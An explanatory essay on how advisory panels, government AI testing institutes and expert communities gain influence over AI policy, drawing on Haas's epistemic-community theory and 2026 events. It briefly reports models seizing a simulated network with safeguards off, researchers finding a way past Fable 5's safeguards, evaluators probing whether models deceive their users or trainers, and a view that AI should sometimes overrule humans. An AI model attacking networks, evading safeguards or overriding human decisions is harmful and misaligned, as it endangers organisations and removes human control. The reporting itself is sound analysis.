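# How expert panels and evaluator communities gain influence over AI policy

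## The bodies, their findings and what counts as influence

Expert influence on AI policy is the effect specialists have on governments' and AI companies' decisions about advanced AI systems. Ministers have to judge whether a new model makes cyberattacks or biological weapons easier, whether its developer can keep it under control, and what to ask of the company before release. Few ministers can answer these questions themselves. The developers know far more, but they have a product to sell, and there is much they don't know either. "Developers still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate", an expert panel wrote in the International AI Safety Report (quoted in Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). Governments have therefore come to rely on outside experts, and some companies now do too.

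### Panels, evaluators and standards bodies

These experts work in bodies of three kinds: advisory panels, evaluators and standards bodies.

An advisory panel is a group of experts who assess evidence for decision-makers and have no power to make rules. The British government convened the panel behind the International AI Safety Report after its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. That panel reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. UN India's *AI explained* describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

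Private organizations and government bodies both test AI models for capabilities and risks. Among the private evaluators, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own and reviews companies' risk assessments, while Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people who use or train it. In government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry, tests advanced models and works, in its own words, "to shape global policymaking". Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now officially named NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

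The term "outside" fits the two government institutes only loosely, because they are outside the companies but not really outside the state. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Committees at standards bodies write technical standards, which firms follow voluntarily or because a law refers to them. CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies, run a joint committee that drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. ISO and IEC, which work worldwide, have a joint committee whose standards include one on how organisations should manage their AI systems.

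### From a finding to a decision

Experts test a model or review the literature, then publish their judgement or send it to someone privately. An official may then use it, leading to a change in a rule, a piece of guidance or a release plan, though most findings never lead to such a change.

At the end of 2026, UK AISI asked AI models to take administrative control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with serious defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

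AISI published the result on 1 December with many caveats. Its staff had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. In a companion post, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

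Interpreting the test result matters as much as the test itself. Two models took over a small artificial network, but somebody has to judge, with incomplete evidence, how worried a hospital or a bank should be. NCSC staff had also helped to review the security architecture of Zero Energy, so the agency that used the finding had helped to produce it.

A panel starts from published research, and an official who takes up its work may still be far from writing any rules. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to "use this shared evidence to act together", according to the United Nations, but he left them to decide what to do with it. Standards committees are closer to producing rules, because firms can already follow the text they agree on.

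### Four degrees of influence

Influence, strictly, is a change in a decision, a legal text or a firm's conduct that would not have happened without the experts' work. Much of what people call influence is weaker. In this broader sense, influence has four degrees: being consulted, being cited, changing the text of a decision, and changing conduct. Only the last two can meet the strict definition. Being consulted or cited is only a sign that somebody is paying attention to the experts.

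One example of consultation is CAISI's part in the Trump administration's 2026 decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline, and officials reportedly briefed the centre's head, Chris Fall, on what it could do. Transformer nonetheless judged that the evaluations had little influence, and attributed the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Consultation can also be open to everyone, though commenters have no guarantee of changing the text. In November 2026 CAISI invited public comments, until 22 February, on the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Uplift is how much better people do a task with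 an AI model than with other tools alone.)

One of the clearest cases of a body being cited came on 30 November 2026. Answering an MP's question at the House of Commons Liaison Committee, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read out two passages from a letter that UK AISI had sent him the day before. The MP published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

Experts change the text of a decision when the wording of a law, an order or official guidance is different because of them. The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test is a small example. Haigh tied the advice to the test result, which he called a significant step up. But it is guidance, not law, and the NCSC had other reasons to write something like it. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the agency in November than in the previous six months combined.

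Conduct changes when a company does something different, such as delaying a release or fixing a flaw. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several of the institute's findings. This is a modest change in conduct, since the companies probably wouldn't have listed these flaws without the tests. Fixing the flaws would be a larger change, but the lists don't prove that the companies did so.

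A promise to act doesn't prove influence either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report and new safety steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR will have changed the company's conduct if Anthropic takes those steps and would not have taken them anyway.

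Experts do not necessarily move through the four degrees in order. A company can fix a flaw without mentioning who found it, and a prime minister can quote a letter at length without changing his plans.

### Why influence is hard to prove

It is hard to show that a decision "would not have happened without" an expert body, because nobody can observe what would have happened in November 2026 without UK AISI. A government may also cite experts for a choice it had already made, because an expert's name makes the choice easier to defend.

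Burnham's appearance shows how hard it is to tell whether AISI's warning led the prime minister to act. On the day he quoted the letter, he also announced an AI Cabinet Committee and set out four guardrails for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves good ends. Burnham planned to make AI the leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

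But Burnham had promised in September, two months before the letter, to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A cyberattack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he suspected that AI tools had enabled it. According to Byrne, a parliamentary report a fortnight earlier had set out many of the same principles. Burnham credited AISI, the heads of the labs and other national leaders.

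AISI may still have had an effect. A letter that arrived the day before the announcement is unlikely to have caused it, but the institute had been talking to him in the preceding days, and its chief technology officer advises him. AISI may also have influenced the September promise.

Researchers have three main ways of getting further. Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step and working out what evidence one would expect to find if each rival explanation were true. Here a researcher would want dated drafts of the guardrails. If Downing Street finished them before AISI gave any advice, that advice cannot have produced them. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim has to pass it to survive. A smoking gun would be a draft containing a sentence that an official had copied from an AISI memo. Process tracing is the only one of the three methods that tests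 cause directly, but it depends on papers that governments tend to keep closed for years.

Citation counts show who is visible to whom, and they are easy to collect and compare across bodies. Transformer made a rough comparison when it observed that the OpenAI and Anthropic documents list several vulnerabilities from UK AISI and none from CAISI. The gap may reflect a difference in influence. But CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, and findings from such tests might never appear in a public document. Citation counts also miss ideas borrowed without credit, and they give citations included only for show the same weight as those that shaped a document.

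Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as who called whom, which options had already been ruled out, and why a minister changed her mind. Associated Press reporters learned from two former officials that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). But people misremember and have reputations to protect. Experts like to think that they mattered, and officials like to think that they followed the evidence. The two former officials also spoke anonymously, which makes their account harder for others to check. Interviews are most useful when researchers learn from them which documents to look for.

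### Causal and principled beliefs

If the experts did change a decision, the next question is what they persuaded officials to believe. It is easy to confuse causal beliefs, which are about what leads to what, with principled beliefs, which are about what is right or worth protecting.

The events of 30 November provide examples of both causal and principled beliefs. UK AISI expressed two causal beliefs in its letter. It wrote that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called itself "highly uncertain". It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's "core principle" that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" is a principled belief.

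Someone might accept Burnham's principle but think the forecast is overblown, and so see little cause for alarm. Someone else might accept the forecast but doubt the word "always" in the principle, believing that a well-made AI system should sometimes be able to overrule a bad human decision. Better tests would help with the first disagreement but not the second, because benchmark scores can't establish who ought to be in charge.

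Most recommendations combine a causal estimate with a value judgement. Even a verdict that a model is safe enough to release depends on how likely the model is to contribute to harm and how much harm is tolerable. Experts are usually better placed than ministers to estimate the likelihood, but it is much less obvious that they have any special standing to decide how much harm to accept. A panel can also agree on the likelihood and disagree on what is tolerable.

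There are five main explanations of how experts gain influence. Some scholars, following the political scientist Peter Haas, argue that experts who share beliefs about causes can guide governments that are unsure what to do. Others argue that influence depends on government demand, because officials choose which experts to heed and when. A third group thinks a panel earns its authority through its procedures for selecting members and weighing evidence. A fourth points to the grants, fellowships and jobs that spread one community's ideas into companies and ministries. A fifth argues that companies control access, so evaluators can find and publish only what developers allow. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

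## The case that shared causal beliefs give experts influence

Officials who don't understand a problem can't easily work out what their government should want done about it. Peter Haas built his theory of expert influence on that difficulty. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how governments come to coordinate their policies on problems such as the loss of the ozone layer. Many scholars of international relations explained such coordination by the power of states or pressure from domestic groups. Haas accepted that both limit what a government can do, but he thought they left officials plenty of room to choose, and that their choices depended on how they or their advisers understood the problem.

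### What the members share

Haas called the advisers he had in mind an epistemic community. This is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about which policies would lead to which results
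- tests of validity, meaning that they agree among themselves on what counts as good evidence
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

An epistemic community differs from a profession or an interest group because its members share both values and causal beliefs. Economists share methods and a good deal of knowledge but not values, so economists as a whole are only a profession, though Keynesian economists might be an epistemic community. Members of an interest group may want the same thing without agreeing on how the world works, and they tend to keep wanting it when the evidence goes against them. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would instead withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs.

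That standard is demanding, and few groups that advise on AI have faced it in public. But Haas required only that experts agree on the knowledge they supply, not that it be true, so on his account an epistemic community can be both influential and wrong.

### From uncertainty to a post in government

In Haas's cases, expert influence starts with officials who don't know how a physical or social process works or what would follow from interfering with it. This differs from uncertainty about a rival's intentions or the likelihood of an event, for which politicians have rules of thumb. Officials may not notice how little they understand until a crisis, such as a scientific discovery reported in the newspapers, upsets their routines. The crisis may also leave them unable to tell who their allies are or which course will keep them in power, so they can rely less on their usual political calculations.

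Officials then look for advice. Experts can explain what is causing the problem, how a remedy might affect other policies, and who stands to gain or lose. Some officials only want support for a policy they have already chosen, or somebody to blame if it fails. Haas thought that experts consulted for these reasons could still steer policy in a direction the politicians hadn't planned.

If officials accept the experts' account of causes, they may revise their idea of what is in their country's interest. They still choose the policy, but from fewer options, because the experts have told them that some won't work.

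Finally, officials delegate work to the experts and give them posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats. The experts brief ministers and draft background papers there, and their account of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Haas put great weight on this step, writing that whether a government acts on a consensus depends on whether the people who hold it can gain and use bureaucratic power. The UK AISI technology chief who also advises the prime minister holds such a post, but her appointment doesn't show whether the prime minister has adopted her causal beliefs.

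### Nuclear strategists and the 1972 treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against nuclear missiles. This was a strange promise, since it left their own citizens exposed. The reasoning came from nuclear strategy. A country with good enough defences might strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival would have to build more missiles or live in fear of attack. If neither side could defend itself, neither would have much reason to start a war.

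Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, claims to show that an American epistemic community developed the theory behind the treaty. The US government chose the community's ideas as the basis for negotiation, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments eventually wrote them into the treaty. The community included analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and scientists on the President's Science Advisory Committee. One of those scientists, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of an earlier government study of nuclear defence. He recalled that its conclusions convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war, a causal belief that could plausibly lead someone to favour arms control.

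Nobody could test the theory, because two nuclear-armed powers had never fought a nuclear war. Adler accepted that the community's knowledge was "imaginary" in this sense, and that leaders treated it as proven anyway. So the case supports the claim that experts can persuade governments of a causal account, but it doesn't show whether the account was right.

The community was also less united than Haas's definition suggests. Adler describes it as several factions that had common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful arms treaties have served several purposes at once because nobody agreed on what arms control was for. On that reading, the ABM Treaty's supporters used it to advance disarmament, stability and national advantage together. A senator who wanted fewer weapons, or an edge over the Soviets, could support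 the treaty without accepting the strategists' theory of stability. Adler's account therefore seems better at explaining where the idea of banning defences came from than why enough people agreed to it.

Some readers take Adler's theory as advice as well as explanation, and hope to repeat the arms controllers' success. *Linkpost*, a post on the effective altruism (EA) movement's forum, recommends Adler's article as evidence that expert communities can sway powerful institutions through strategic action. It calls the arms controllers "in many ways similar to the EA community", many of whose members work on AI risk.

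### The ozone layer and two objections

Haas's own case study in the 1992 issue is about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Atmospheric scientists had come to believe that CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Haas argued that these scientists, together with officials who shared their values and accepted their causal analysis, alerted governments to the danger and helped select the policies that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

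Haas's strongest evidence is his report that corporate atmospheric scientists stuck to their scientific beliefs even though these ran against their company's immediate economic needs. An explanation based on material interests would predict the opposite. However, this is only one group of scientists, and their steadfastness doesn't show how much they changed the treaty.

Karen Litfin reached a different view of the same negotiations in her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that the science left room for more than one policy, and that how people framed the evidence mattered more than any consensus about it. Much of the framing came from intermediaries she called knowledge brokers, who put the research into terms negotiators could use. Her central example is the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. Scientists had not yet settled its cause when governments negotiated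 the protocol, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out of their deliberations. According to Litfin, it still made them more willing to act as a precaution.

Haas can partly answer this objection, because he says epistemic communities frame issues for debate. He can also argue that the frame would have persuaded nobody without the underlying chemistry. But if an unexplained ozone hole helped move the negotiators, he has to concede that full agreement on causes wasn't necessary for the science to have influence.

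James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar, asked in a commentary for the same issue how a group of experts turns a shared belief into a binding agreement. He described an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers. To succeed, its members have to recruit enough others to form a winning coalition and overcome anyone with the power to block them. The recruits don't have to believe the science, since a chemical company, for example, might support a ban on CFCs because it expects to sell the substitute.

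Haas thought experts needed more than argument to win. He counted building coalitions among their tasks, and he wrote that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow them. His remaining disagreement with Sebenius is about why allies join. If they change their minds about what causes the damage, Haas's mechanism explains the result. If they join because somebody offered them a good deal, Sebenius explains it better, and the experts' beliefs explain only what the coalition asked for.

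### Cross's revision

Cross (2013) responded to the theory's many critics in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Some had said that Haas's followers took experts' access to decision-makers for granted. Cross replied that many epistemic communities sit inside government, where access is easy. The US government had itself selected the original members of Adler's arms control community.

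Another critic, Claire Dunlop, had complained that Haas never made clear which of the four shared things matters most. This leaves it unclear how much influence depends on causal beliefs in particular. Cross didn't address this question directly. She proposed that communities vary in strength, and that the more cohesive ones have more influence. She looked for cohesion in how members are selected and trained, how often and how informally they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. National ambassadors to the EU, for example, get their instructions from their capitals and have a strong incentive to bargain hard, but Cross found that their common culture led them to look for agreement.

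Cross offered the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for others to test. It changes the theory significantly, because she expects a socially close group to overcome early disagreements about substance. Its members might then agree because they trained together and like each other, and an official would have trouble telling that kind of agreement from agreement based on evidence.

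Cross also sorted earlier scholars' findings on when experts are persuasive into five conditions, drawing on a summary by Anthony Zito. Experts do better when:

- the issue is uncertain, and especially when it is also politically prominent
- they can reach the decision-makers and anticipate what other participants will want
- they work on the opening terms of a debate, or on its technical phases
- they are more cohesive and surer of their aims than their competitors, and share high professional standing
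- the policy field is "coherent", with respected numerical data, natural rather than social systems to study, and institutions whose norms fit the experts' goals.

Later writers credit the list to Cross, but she disagreed with part of it. She thought uncertainty is nearly always present in international affairs. It gives experts room to act, and a crisis may lead officials to call on them more often, but she doubted that more uncertainty makes experts more likely to get their way.

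### Belfield's verdict on AI researchers in 2020

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the five conditions to AI. He defined the "AI community" broadly to include researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, mostly in the United States and Europe. Between 2013 and 2019, its members campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without human control. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, and Google employees protested against their company's military work. Belfield judged that the conditions favoured the community, then asked whether those conditions would last.

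| Condition | Belfield's judgement in early 2020 | What he expected next |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and prominent issue | Met: AI's effects were new, complex and politically prominent | Novelty would fade, but complexity and prominence would remain |
| Access and anticipation | Met: members could reach senior people in companies and governments, and had foreseen national positions in the weapons talks | Access would continue; whether they would go on anticipating others was open |
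| Coherent policy field | Met for the most part: researchers had good data on bias and on how often AI systems make mistakes | Data would improve, though data on the human cost of autonomous weapons would be missing until armies used them |
| Early or technical phase | Met: activism in 2015 had helped to set the terms of debate | Terms would harden, though new capabilities might keep raising new problems |
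| Cohesive and credible coalition | Fairly well met: the community seemed more cohesive than its opponents and had high status | Unclear, above all on whether to work with the military |

These are one researcher's judgements from February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. Belfield concluded that the community's opportunity for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear, and he said whether the community would stay cohesive was a key research question. His remark about new capabilities still held in 2026, when officials were getting test results, such as those from the Zero Energy test, for which they had no settled policy.

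Belfield judges the policy field more generously than the original condition allows. The scholars Cross summarised thought that experts do better on natural systems, such as the environment, than on social ones. Belfield wrote instead about technical systems interacting with society, which suits AI better. A chemist can say what CFCs do in the upper atmosphere without predicting how people will behave, but experts on AI misuse usually have to make such predictions.

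It is also doubtful how many of the successes can be credited to an epistemic community. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and the company decided not to renew it. Belfield himself also suggests that employers had to listen to AI workers because such workers were scarce and hard to replace. A company can give in to staff it needs without accepting any of their causal beliefs. The European Commission's group of 52 AI experts comes closer to Haas's mechanism. Belfield reported strong indications from Commissioner Margrethe Vestager that coming EU regulation would build on the group's work, although that was a statement of intent at the time. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had put the issue on the international agenda but had not won a ban. Other scholars doubted that experts on military AI were a coherent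 enough group to repeat what the nuclear strategists had done.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Haas suggested that researchers map the causal beliefs of each expert and compare the maps. UK AISI's test on the simulated Zero Energy network can serve as an example. Suppose that an expert who has read the result recommends that developers offer a model's full hacking ability only to customers whom they have vetted. The argument runs roughly like this:

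1. In the test, GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the network's research systems in every completed run.
2. The model could also break into real, well-defended organisations.
3. People who mean harm could use the model with its safeguards off, or get around them.
4. The model would let these people carry out attacks that they could not manage, or would not attempt, with other tools.
5. Some of the extra attacks would do serious damage, for example by shutting down a hospital.
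6. Vetting customers would keep the ability from many of the attackers.

The first statement is a measurement, and an official can reasonably take it from AISI. The other five are causal beliefs, and the recommendation needs all of them to be true. If an official thought each one 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. She might still act, because a one-in-three chance of preventing serious attacks could be well worth some inconvenience to customers. But vetting also slows down people who defend networks, and deciding whether the benefit outweighs these harms is a value judgment.

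Other recommendations, such as the NCSC's advice to revisit risk assessments, require an official to believe less. She can agree with that advice if she thinks statements 2 to 5 might be true, whether or not she thinks vetting works. Haigh left statement 2 open with his caveat about hardened organisations, so his modest advice fits the evidence he had.

The map also shows whether experts who agree on a safeguard agree on causes. One supporter of vetting customers may worry about criminals, while another may fear that the model itself will attack networks without being told to. If that is the danger, statements 3 and 4 hardly matter and vetting does little to reduce it. The two could sign the same letter, but in Haas's terms they would be allies, not members of one epistemic community. They would also react differently to new evidence. If a study found that criminals did no better with the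 model than with ordinary hacking tools, statement 4 would fail, and an expert who relied on it ought to drop the recommendation.

### What the theory predicts

Haas expected experts to matter most when officials are uncertain, especially when a government regulates something for the first time and has no firm views. If he is right, experts should change more of the wording of a first AI law than of later amendments to it. An increase in invitations to advise after a crisis would fit both Haas's view and Cross's doubts, so only changes in decisions, texts or conduct can show which of them is right.

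Experts should also have more influence when they agree than when they are divided. Haas noted that when experts divide into factions, governments tend to settle the issue on political grounds. Cross gives the example of cholera. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul air caused it. After they reached a consensus in the 1890s, governments were able to enact international sanitary rules for the first time. In AI, surveys of expert opinion and the fate of two Californian bills allow a rough test. It would count against Haas if divided experts got their way about as often as united ones, or if governments regularly adopted the recommendations of united experts without accepting their reasons.

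The remaining prediction is that experts have the most influence while a policy is new. Zito concluded from his study of EU acid rain policy that experts are more likely to be influential before anyone knows what a change will cost. The experts who persuaded governments to include services in trade talks lost influence once governments adopted the idea. But Haas's point about posts implies that experts who have moved into ministries and regulators by then should keep some of their influence.

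New policies usually involve uncertainty too, so it is hard to tell whether newness or uncertainty gives experts their influence. A better test would be an AI rule that officials regard as settled until a new capability makes them uncertain again. If experts outside government then regained their influence, uncertainty would be the more likely cause, because the policy would no longer be new.

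## The case that governments choose which experts to heed

Even an uncertain official has to choose an adviser. A minister who worries that AI will help hackers can ask an intelligence agency, an academic panel, a government testing institute or the company that built the model, and she can expect different answers from each. She can also wait a year before asking anyone. On what might be called the demand view of influence, experts are always offering advice, and their beliefs matter less than officials' choices about when to seek it, from whom, and for what purpose.

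Haas thought that experts could steer even officials who consulted them only for political cover, but on the demand view, officials can stop listening once experts begin to steer them. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can force a ministry or a company to act on a test result. A government that dislikes its advisers' conclusions can rewrite their mandate, replace their director or keep their reports private without showing that they were wrong.

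Governments may also change advisers for the better reason that the evidence has changed. Supporting the demand view therefore requires cases in which officials' interest shifted while the evidence stayed the same or shifted in the opposite direction.

### Kalish on the United States and China

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement, Kalish (2025) asks why an international coalition of researchers and advocates failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China. Kalish studied both countries from 2015 to 2024 and judged that the coalition had many features of an epistemic community, so its shared beliefs were apparently not enough to secure lasting influence.

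Kalish attributes this to competition between great powers. Under President Biden, American officials were at first open to safety regulation, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and a wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage then prevailed. The Chinese state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first in its policy. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a strong community of experts when the experts' agenda conflicts with governments' ideas of power and technological dominance.

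The comparison is somewhat persuasive because the two political systems have so little in common. If experts were pushed aside in both, neither American elections nor Chinese censorship is likely to be the whole explanation. But the two countries are also each other's main rivals, and both have large AI industries that their leaders want to grow, so two cases can't show whether rivalry or money was the cause. They do show that experts can share beliefs and still be pushed aside, though Haas never said that shared beliefs were enough.

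The period Kalish covers also ends before the US government began to treat some American models as security threats. It tightened its oversight of new models in 2026 partly because it feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse them, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. So rivalry can also make a government want warnings about AI, at least when they concern its rivals.

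### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government made catastrophic risk the main subject of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States also announced the first two government institutes for AI safety.

Fifteen months later France hosted a summit in the same series and called it the AI Action Summit. It focused on investment and economic opportunity, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech. The American and British governments refused to sign the closing statement, which discussed AI ethics, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

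The experts had not withdrawn their warnings. The panel that Britain convened after Bletchley published its 2025 International AI Safety Report on 29 January, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judged that the evidence for catastrophic risks was inconclusive but still accumulating. The experts' beliefs therefore do not easily explain why governments were losing interest while experts had more to tell them.

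Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 is only part of the explanation. Kraus points out that France began planning its summit well before the American election. The French government had also already changed its position on regulation. It proposed rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105 million, which gave France a company to protect. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

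Still, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that some of the experts' allies had damaged their own credibility. In his account, safety advocates had used the danger of AI-assisted pathogens to make the risk vivid to officials, but evidence then suggested that the biological risk from models of the time was limited. If he is right, some officials reasonably lost interest because of the evidence, a possibility that proponents of the demand view tend to overlook.

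### What changed at the two institutes

After the Paris summit, the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". It also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it the extra task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

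The British institute seems to have lost little when it was renamed. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues put its budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100, and it continued to test models for dangerous capabilities. It had also survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024. But its mandate had narrowed, so anyone who wanted official research on bias now had to look elsewhere.

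The American institute lost more. Its founding director resigned soon after Trump took office. The United States had promised $11 million to an international network of such institutes, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the administration largely dismantled. By 2026 UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. But two people familiar with CAISI told the publication that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had since the Biden years.

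In 2026 CAISI lost control over its leadership and its findings. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

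Nothing in these reports suggests that officials had found fault with CAISI's tests. Some developers thought highly of the centre, and OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to the administration about preserving the centre's power. Hindustan Times describes a contest over who should evaluate models, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted a larger say.

### How Chinese experts got an institute

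China launched its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that other governments had left China out when they formed their network of institutes. The association gave China a way to take part in international discussions.

Singer and colleagues credit the association to a small group of well-connected experts. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, and President Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that wrote a 2021 government document calling for AI to remain under human control. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All three work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the association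 uses the university's address and a Tsinghua telephone number. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council.

These experts already had ways to reach the leadership, since academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior party figures. International meetings gave them a model to copy. Zeng and other Chinese experts had signed statements on extreme AI risk alongside Western scientists in 2023, and the British and American institutes made them keener to have their own. Several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at a conference in June 2024. In July the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks they meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become the national institute.

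The resulting association is a network of existing universities and research centres, so the government did not have to choose among them. In mid-2025 it had no obvious staff or budget of its own and did not test models, though some of its members did. Its website seemed to be only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. If so, the experts got their institution because it was useful abroad, and in a form that did not constrain Chinese companies.

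Singer and colleagues think the association's experts may also be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed domestic safety commitments that resemble an international set from 2024. But China's leaders like to keep technology under control, so they had their own reasons to monitor AI. In an October 2025 follow-up in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the same researchers still saw obstacles to the association's influence.

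### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Fable has stronger safeguards so that the public can use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around those safeguards before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

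On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday afternoon, a source at Anthropic said, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

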